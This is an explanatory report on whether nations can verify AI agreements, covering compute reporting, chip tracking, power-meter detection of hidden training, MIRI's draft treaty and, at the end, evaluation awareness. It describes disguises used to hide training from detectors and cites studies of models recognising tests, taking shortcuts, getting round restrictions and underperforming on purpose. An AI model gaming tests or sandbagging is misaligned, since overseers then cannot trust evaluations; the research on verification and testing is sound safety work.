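- Inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second.
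- Few companies have enough of it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The Board admitted that the ability to restrict chips also makes them contentious, since some countries already use export controls to keep chips from others. A country subject to those controls may reasonably wonder whether a verification system would have other purposes.

### Reporting through the companies that supply computing

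Under the Board's most concrete proposal, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check for this notification before giving the developer access. Governments could later turn this into a licensing system, in which only certified developers could use enough computing power to train such models. The Board compared the suppliers to airlines that check passenger lists and banks that check their customers' identities.

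The system would at first cover only large training runs, and the Board gave more than 10^26 operations as an example of "large". If the trend the Board described continued, with compute doubling every six months, there would be ten doublings in five years. A limit that caught only the largest run today would then be about a thousand times too low to do so, and the smaller developers the Board wanted to spare would have to do the paperwork too. Governments could raise the limit, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

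The Board called this system technologically feasible and left the political difficulties for others to assess. It did mention that renting computing in a country that does not take part would be a way around such controls. A second problem is that a supplier can act as a check only if it is independent of whoever is training the model. A company that trains models in its own data centres would be checking its own notification, and a government that runs a secret project would be checking itself. The proposal would therefore work better for a regulator that wants to know what companies are doing than for a country that distrusts a rival government.

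### From two years to never

For verification between rivals, the Board was more interested in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to AI chips that report or limit how the chips are used. These could confirm facts about a training run without revealing the developer's secrets or requiring an auditor both sides trust. They would need protection against tampering and smuggling, and several countries would have to examine the designs for "backdoors".

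The Board reported no consensus on whether such mechanisms could work between states. The most optimistic experts expected large-scale production to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

This is probably the brief's most useful finding for a legislator, and it is easy to overlook because the document is mostly hopeful. Eight months later, Aguirre told Canadian members that a verification scheme was "absolutely feasible" and pointed to security features in chips. He may be right, but the members would have benefited from knowing that other experts considered hardware checks between states impossible. The Board did not report who gave each estimate, how many people shared it or what the pessimists thought would go wrong, so a reader cannot tell whether "impossible" was the view of one sceptic or half the room.

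The low estimate goes only as far as production at scale, after which countries would still have to get the new hardware into enough data centres. The Board thought it would take a few years to develop sophisticated checks on chips and put them into enough of the world's computing. It suggested starting in the meantime with reports from developers and records that are hard to falsify. It also listed ways to protect secrets, from existing hardware features to neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard jointly.

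### What the Board took from the researchers

The notes to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief show where some of its ideas came from. According to the Board, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was developing the proposal for reporting and licensing. A draft of the study by Harack and colleagues supplied three purposes of verification, which are to detect violations, deter them, and let countries show that they are complying. The same draft was one of two sources for the idea of neutral data centres. Trager was also a co-author of a 2024 paper on regulating AI through cloud companies, which the Board cited for its comparison with banks and airlines.

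The list of routes to verification has an older source in a 2020 paper by Brundage and many co-authors, which the Board cited twice. That paper divided the ways to support claims about AI into institutions, software and hardware. The hardware proposals also resemble work by the two reviewers, Dalrymple and Ammann. They had helped to design a secure device attached to AI chips that could check compliance with flexible rules, and the brief describes future hardware that could attest to any property of a computation, or even enforce it. Reviewers ought to know the subject, but these two were also more likely than most people to believe that the hardware could work. The brief does include the opposite view.

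The brief left out other ideas or kept only part of them. MIRI studies verification because it fears that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Scher's research there examines how countries could monitor and enforce limits on its development. The Board mentioned military uses, weaker international norms and instability between major powers, but not extinction. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the title of a paper in the notes. The same note lists a 2023 paper by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil, which proposed a treaty with a worldwide cap on computing. The Board cited it as background on the risks and did not discuss the cap.

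Leaving out the halt probably made the brief more useful to diplomats. A government that thinks Miotti is wrong about superintelligence might still want to know how many chips a rival has. But the purpose affects how good the checks need to be. Modest errors may be tolerable in a system meant to build confidence, whereas MIRI would want one that could find every serious hidden project. The Board did not say which standard it meant.

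The Board also left out some of the harder problems. It did not address distributed training, although Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, which would weaken the argument that large installations are easy to detect. It recommended protecting whistleblowers but did not discuss Baker's concern that a state might suppress them. Employees can report a company to their government, but they may be charged with treason if they report a secret government project to foreign inspectors.

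Most of what the Board's six-page brief omitted from the book-length study would have made verification look harder. A brief that short could not include everything, and the Board suggested that it could examine other approaches in later briefs.

### What the brief's UN logo means

According to a disclaimer on the brief's first page, the views are those of the Board's independent scientists and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, its agencies or scientists in general. A second disclaimer, above the section on challenges and proposals, repeats that the recommendations are not the UN's position. No government voted on the brief, and the participants in the roundtable did not necessarily agree with it. A campaigner can fairly tell a parliament that a UN advisory board considers compute a promising basis for verification, but not that the UN has adopted the idea.

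One UN agency, the ITU, cited the brief in its 2025 report on AI governance and repeated the brief's list of things to verify. The ITU wrote that verification "will be essential" for turning voluntary principles into coordinated action, and compared it with verification in arms control and climate agreements. The Board had written more cautiously that verification could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks.

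### The Panel's different meaning of "verification"

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called AI verification "an open challenge", but it defined verification as assessing whether AI systems function as intended. A company could make that assessment on its own and still be unable to convince a rival government, which was the problem the Board had addressed.

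Some of the Panel's evidence applies to both meanings. It found that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves, without outside verification. The Panel warned that models may detect that they are being tested and score below their ability. It noted that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit, which is a reason for caution about any treaty that relies on members to check one another.

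The Panel and the Board also used similar facts about the concentration of computing for different purposes. The Panel reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, and that single companies dominate several steps in making chips. It worried about dependence and the concentration of political power. The Board saw concentration as an advantage, because a verification system would need fewer companies to cooperate. But the countries with the least computing power might see little benefit in a system that depends on computing staying concentrated.

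At the press briefing on 1 July, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. According to the UN transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, and later explained that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to present the evidence. Ressa said this neutrality made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She also described the findings as the minimum all the members agreed on after they had spent about a month and a half writing the report.

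Their reasoning explains why the Panel did not propose inspections, but the Panel could still study them. Whether a chip can reliably report its activity to a hostile government is a scientific question. The Panel could investigate and explain the disagreement between optimists and pessimists that the Board reported, without telling any country to sign a treaty. It plans to publish thematic briefs, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

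### Verification at the Geneva dialogue

Guterres opened the Dialogue on 6 July by asking for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He also told delegates that the Dialogue was about civilian AI. That scope made it an awkward place to discuss the arms race that had motivated the Board's brief, because chatbot companies and armies can use the same chips.

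The session on safe AI took place the next morning. The transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that many speakers wanted better evidence for claims about safety. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session, said that the world needed a common way to prove that people were applying AI principles, rather than more principles. She proposed that, before the 2027 meeting, countries agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways to report incidents, and work towards accepting each other's tests and audits.

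An executive from the technology company Infosys explained why it would be hard for countries to rely on each other's audits. His company had tried to use AI to match the requirements in different sets of rules. He said that "transparency" under an international standard meant that a company could explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant that the company could produce sufficient evidence, such as system logs. An auditor could therefore approve a company under one set of rules without checking for what the other requires. Countries would first have to compare the individual requirements.

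Pakistan's delegate raised the question of who would do the checking. He said that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess, and he wanted shared tools and pooled expertise because developing countries would otherwise have to accept assurances they could not verify. This is also a strong point about the Board's proposals, since a country without specialists would have to take another country's word for what the chips reported.

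Nonprofits were well represented and raised a wide range of concerns. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, co-chaired the session and called for more disclosure by companies and for outside evaluation. She also announced a public website where organisations can report their progress on responsible AI. The site will be useful, but it relies on what they choose to disclose. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group, was more concerned about faked images and video, and wanted third parties to oversee the tools that identify them. A speaker from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, called for shared safety standards for AI agents. The lists of floor speakers that the chairs read out did not include MIRI, ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute.

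These proposals were all about testing products, labelling content or auditing companies, and none would help one government find out whether another was secretly training a model. A side event may have come closest to that subject. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, mentioned verification systems there while arguing that countries could cooperate despite their distrust. She also praised a project involving the Future of Life Institute.

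The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later identified four areas of emerging agreement, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Verification was not among them. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the Dialogue produces nothing binding, and governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which reduces its political weight.

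The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. If countries meet Bogantes Zamora's deadline for a shared vocabulary, "verification" would be a good word to include, because the UN's scientific bodies do not yet agree on what it means.

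## Can one country check how much AI computing another is doing?

A country can check only part of another's AI computing, and only with that country's help. Inspectors could already visit the largest data centres, count the chips and stay to guard them. But no country can yet be confident that a rival has no hidden chips, or tell reliably what the declared ones are computing without seeing secrets their owner would refuse to show. Experts disagree about whether features built into the chips could change that, and the UN board's expert estimates ranged from two years to never.

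To confirm that a country is keeping to an agreed limit on AI training, a verifier has to account for all the relevant chips, locate them, and determine whether they are training a model or only running one. A cheat needs only one of these checks to fail and, as Baker and four co-authors point out, will pick the one least likely to catch them, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part.

Two technical reports describe most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), published by MIRI, covers three example policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating party is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on AI and billions more on hiding it.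 Baker's report, published by RAND, draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

### Counting the chips

A new AI chip is easiest to count before it leaves the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes two bottlenecks besides TSMC's dominance: three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, don't believe anyone could currently build a secret plant for frontier AI chips. Inspectors could enter each chip in a registry at the factory and track it through packaging, sale and installation. Scher and Thiergart thought countries could set up a registry within a year.

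Tracking new chips does not cover those that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to their owners. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Most of the untraced chips are presumably doing ordinary work, but 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware, could carry out a very large training run in 100 days. That is less than 1% of the untraced stock.

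Sales records would narrow the gap, since a government can compel distributors on its own territory to hand them over, but they would help less with smuggling. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range so wide that it suggests outsiders know very little about the trade.

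### Finding the buildings

Even a perfect sales record would show only who bought a chip, not which building it is in. Satellites can reliably detect, mainly by its cooling equipment, a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Heavy electricity use is another clue, though aluminium smelters also use a lot. The group that drafted the treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has been secretly turned into a data centre.

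Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI has identified sites with only 15% of the world's AI chips, but it was looking for large sites and used public sources. An intelligence agency should do considerably better. Scher and colleagues thought that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They were unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expected those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

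Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, especially because they too expect developers to get better at spreading training over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion after comparing eight proposals for international agreements and asking which part of each would fail first if a dangerous model needed fewer and fewer chips. They found that guarding known chips would get more expensive but still work, and tracking new chips would mostly still work, but finding hidden chips would become impossible.

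The simplest method for declared sites needs no new technology. Countries would list their AI data centres, inspectors would check a random sample of the chips by serial number, and cameras and guards at the exits would make sure no chips left. Scher and Thiergart argued more generally that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, which is their report's most useful idea for a government that needs to act quickly. An inspector standing next to a chip can confirm its location even if the chip has no way to report it. The political difficulty is persuading the United States and China to let each other's inspectors enter and stay in their most valuable buildings.

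A chip could also report its location. Servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The method is imprecise, but it would show whether a chip sold in Texas had moved to another continent. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the method was two to four years away, and doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough to stop a government from extracting them.

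### Training or only running?

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. Switching them off would make this check unnecessary, but it would also shut down every chatbot and medical tool that runs on them. The other methods are designed to let permitted work continue.

One of them limits communication between groups of chips. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers, but much less data has to travel between groups when a finished model answers questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a text chatbot, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the best options if countries needed verification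 soon, because it uses existing networking equipment and nobody has to see any code. But it might block some permitted uses, such as working with video, and a new way of training that needs less communication would make it ineffective.

In another method, the operator logs everything its chips do, and a verifier reruns random pieces of the logged work to see whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a secret training run. This could reveal much more than a limit on communication would, including which model the operator trained and on what data. But the verifier's machines need the operator's confidential code and model to repeat the work.

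Measuring electricity is less intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this approach in the second half of 2026 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current in five-second stretches while the chip trained or ran 17 models and did 25 kinds of other work. A classifier then told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was identifiable mainly by the distinctive way the chip draws power when it updates the model.

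The researchers also tried to evade detection by disguising training in four ways. An improved classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, though it had not seen them before. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time until the researchers added a rule aimed at the update, after which it caught at least 98%. This is encouraging, but they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, and a government would try disguises that nobody had written a rule for.

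Kimpson (2026) avoided that problem in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by training a detector only on permitted work, so that it flags anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip. The detector caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but if 10,000 chips behaved like this one, a verifier would face more than a thousand false alarms an hour. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator contaminates that recording, the detector can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally.

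Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a building's power supply could be enough. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute together and then pause together to share results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Using an inexpensive meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The strongest of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. A large run lasts for weeks, which gives more chances to detect it, although a disguise that works one day may well work the next.

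These figures come from simulated power data, since the researchers had no real data centre to measure. The method detects a rhythm in power use, so it also flags work other than training that has a similar rhythm.

In small experiments, the strongest method of hiding AI computing from power meters required 93–267% more computing for the same result, or roughly two to four times as much in total. That might well make a company give up, but it might not stop a government that believes it is racing for permanent dominance. Scher and Thiergart wanted verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Power meters would slow a run by far less than that, so they would have to deter governments through the risk of being caught.

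*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI machines. A verifier could later compare this record with the operator's declarations. The design does not address undeclared chips.

All of this helps with training much more than with inference. The draft treaty acknowledges that checking whether anyone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 it described existing models as probably not capable enough for this to matter much yet, but warned that checking would get harder the longer countries waited.

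### Six layers of checks

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker proposed combining them. The report describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep signed records of their work | A skilled attacker could probably break the features in existing chips |
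| Network taps | Record data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The most complete versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power and other physical signals, to see whether declared work accounts for them | Imprecise, and may need a sensor for every chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | Help and reward employees who report violations | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
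| Interviews with personnel | Question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The last three are the closest to being ready, because they need no inventions and governments have used them for decades. Baker expected that a determined state could still get round the first three. The report outlines a plausible answer to every difficulty it identifies, but these answers are still on paper and have yet to be built into a device and tested against attack.

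Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government running a secret project could choose a smaller, more loyal team, and would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The protection from six layers of verification depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, and each has an even chance of catching a violation, a violation escapes all six once in 64 attempts. But a state that frightens its employees out of reporting a violation has probably also coached them for interviews. If the three layers that rely on people and spies succeed or fail together, they amount to one layer, and a violation escapes once in 16 attempts. These numbers are invented, and Baker calls the layers "largely" rather than completely independent, but a government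 would still be unwise to treat them as six separate guarantees.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would check

MIRI published its draft in November 2025, the same month Malo Bourgon mentioned it in Ottawa. The draft envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, and includes specific numbers, which it describes as best guesses.

| Quantity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
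| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 operations and those limits | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place or connected together | Must be in a declared site that inspectors monitor |

The ban would start at a level of training computation that many existing models already exceed. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Nobody could recall the ones already available to download, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit on training them further.

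Anyone planning a run in the monitored range would have to report it in advance and show the coalition's technical staff all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing at the site. Monitoring at every declared site could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, reports from the chips, and repeat runs of declared work. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

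The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. The paper estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A person with an exempt cluster could therefore do a small training run in secret, but a forbidden one would take years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would come under the rule by accident.

Sixteen chips is also far below the size at which the authors expect detection to become difficult. The draft gives each country 120 days to find all its clusters above that size and move them into declared sites. But the timetable in its appendix allows one day to find sites with more than 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and about two years for the rest. If the appendix is right, most countries would miss the deadline and break the treaty simply because they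 could not find all their own chips in time. The authors mention a staged deadline as an alternative, which looks like the better choice.

### How many chips does a limit allow?

Scher and colleagues give an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second. Real training falls well short of the peak, so suppose that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of it. One hundred days contain 8.64×10^6 seconds. A run of 10^26 operations, the UN board's example of a large one, then needs

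10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw up to about 20 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for whole sites imply roughly one kilowatt per chip, which brings the total to about 29 megawatts. A building that draws this much power should be easy to find by satellite.

A run of 10^24 operations needs only 290 chips for the same 100 days, and about 0.3 megawatts. The assumptions behind the draft treaty include faster training in a less precise number format, at about 10^15 useful operations a second, which would cut the number to fewer than 120 chips. Either way, the banned run would fit into a site far too small for satellites to detect reliably. Finding it would have to depend on sales records, domestic police and informants.

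Better algorithms will shrink these numbers. One historical estimate, used for the draft treaty, is that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they fall to about a sixth. The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, assuming developers keep using H100s for 100 days.

| Time from now | Chips and power with a threefold yearly gain | Chips and power with a sixfold yearly gain |
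| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 29,000 (29 MW) | 29,000 (29 MW) |
| One year | 9,600 (10 MW) | 4,800 (5 MW) |
| Two years | 3,200 (3 MW) | 800 (0.8 MW) |
| Three years | 1,100 (1 MW) | 130 (0.1 MW) |

At the faster rate, it takes about seven months for the project to shrink from a size that satellites can reliably detect to one they may well miss. After three years it fits in a server room. Newer chips would make the site smaller still, because they do more work for the same electricity. The later rows are rough guides, because an average rate of progress may not hold for every kind of model or for small runs.

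If a government then keeps its limit at 10^26 operations, inspectors can still find any site big enough to break the rule, but developers can build equally dangerous models without breaking it. If it lowers the limit each year to keep up, the rule still covers the dangerous models, but inspectors have to find ever smaller sites.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A notification rule set at the UN board's example threshold would have missed them. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had usually been too high, so a foreign government relying on them could have wrongly accused the company of breaking a limit. But he still considered computing perhaps the most important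 resource for AI research, so a count of all a company's chips may remain informative for longer than a limit on any one training run.

Treaty designers have proposed ways to keep the limit up to date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil wanted countries to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. With a sixfold gain between meetings, each meeting would have to cut the limit by more than 80% to keep it equally strict. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

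The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because such research would let small exempt clusters train stronger models. After one year of sixfold progress in training efficiency, 16 chips could match today's 10^24-operation model in about four months instead of two years. To enforce the ban, verifiers would have to interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations, since developing a better algorithm may take little more than a few people and a whiteboard. The drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. Their reasoning holds if the aim is to stop superintelligence for decades, but checking what researchers are working on is much harder than counting chips.

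Baker sees a more modest purpose for verification. He accepts that a fixed limit on computing probably can't prevent a dangerous ability forever. Verification would instead watch the most advanced projects, where new abilities appear first, and give everyone else time to prepare defences before those abilities become cheap. This goal fits the arithmetic better, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that the first superintelligence would be fatal and that no defence would work.

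### Secrets, tampering and time

Governments will worry that verification is a cover for spying, and they have some reason to. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models, and even their internal numbers. A probe that can recognise training might therefore reveal more than the probe's owner admits. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal less, which is another advantage.

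For checks that need the code itself, Baker suggests a small, jointly secured data centre. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, so it could trust the results. The country under inspection would control the room, search everyone who left and restrict what the machines could send out, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail". Neither side would have to trust the other's good intentions. Nuclear inspectors have long accepted escorts for similar reasons. The equipment is the weak point, because each side has to be sure that the other hasn't hidden something in it.

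Chip security has a poor record against tampering. Baker cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. In 2024, Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. A flaw built into an AI chip may be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker proposes putting the security into separate devices attached to the chips. These can be simple, both sides can examine the design, and inspectors can take a random sample apart. But precise checks might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

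A device that can switch off a rival's chips also creates a risk of sabotage or blackmail. Baker would require several parties to approve any shutdown, which makes abuse less likely but could let a violator's allies block enforcement.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. The best argument that they are manageable is that a secret stockpile cannot grow if countries track every new chip, and most AI chips have a working life of only a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore say that a search for hidden chips would be needed only when an agreement begins. The draft treaty counters that the number of unmonitored chips matters, however small a share of the world's total they become. Better algorithms strengthen that argument, because they might let a shrinking stockpile train more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold each year, a stockpile could lose half its chips each year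 and its effective computing power would still grow.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they had reviewed were not ready. In November 2025 the draft treaty still used an estimate from early 2024 that the best security features for chips would take two to five years to develop, because no significant progress had been identified since. The electricity tests show that some of the work can be done quickly and cheaply. Kimpson did his with one chip and no co-authors. Testing in a working data centre, where the operator is free to invent new disguises, is a much bigger step and needs a company or government willing to provide the site.

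If a crisis came before better verification methods were ready, countries would have to start with inspectors, cameras and slow cables between groups of chips, and switch chips off where those weren't enough. These measures could work at declared sites. The longer governments delayed developing better methods, the more of the world's AI services they would have to shut down to be sure that nobody was training AI models.

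## Can anyone check what a model will do, or whether a company kept its promises?

If a company gives them access, outsiders can check what its model did in a particular test and whether the company took the steps it promised. Nobody can yet certify how a model will behave in all other situations. Counting the chips a company uses doesn't help with either question, because a careful company and a reckless one may use the same number.

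Malo Bourgon of MIRI warned Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025) that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness".

### How well do models recognise a test?

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an influential 2025 study by Needham and colleagues at the MATS research programme and the safety lab Apollo Research. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked the models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

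Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task with tools. Human reviewers were nearly perfect on the agent transcripts, at 0.996, but scored 0.81 on ordinary chats. The models used clues such as odd formatting and fake web pages. They also classified many real conversations as tests. This might help a regulator, because a model that classifies everything as a test is less likely to behave differently in real use.

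*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team found that a question that works well on one model can work badly on another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The real conversations came from public collections, which probably differ from the companies' everyday traffic. The method also assumes that a model answers honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test, which nobody has checked.

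Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months. A treaty inspector would therefore face the problem in both the United States and China.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked, and it might never do the same unprompted. Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%, so anyone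 who counted only those remarks would have thought the newer model less aware.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

OpenAI found that AI agents responded worse to warnings they came across during a task when they were being tested than in real use, the reverse of the obvious fear that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs but only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

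The explanation seems to be that the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. When a model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, the figure fell to 22.8%, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was about, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results a lot. The sample was small, at six models, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

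Other evidence supports the original fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this tentative, and it rests on one task and a couple of days' work. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not.

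Those robot figures show only a correlation, but researchers have also directly altered models' awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. Donnelly and colleagues, however, cite an experiment that found small effects at most in models with publicly available weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

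So Bourgon was right that safety tests are weaker when models recognise them, but the error can go in either direction and its size varies from model to model. The tests can still help a customer choose the safer of two models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* noted that models that did better in its test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. But a regulator that sets a pass mark also needs the score itself to be right.

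Even if no model ever recognised a test, testing could miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A thousand realistic tests would miss this about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905), yet a million real tasks a day would produce about 100 failures. OpenAI therefore also uses AI "auditors", which use a lot of computing power to search for failures and adapt the scenario after each attempt. They have caught models getting round restrictions. If an auditor finds a failure, that is solid evidence, but if it finds none, it may simply not have searched hard enough.

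Test results can also mislead an outside tester in other ways. OpenAI warns in its guidance on third-party evaluations that a model may do too well because the questions were in its training data, or too badly because the task was impossible. It may also refuse to answer, so the tester can't tell whether it could have. In tests of dangerous abilities, the most awkward possibility is that the model underperforms on purpose. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on its own or because people had told it to, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. An inspector testing a rival's model would have to consider both possibilities.

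### Looking inside the model

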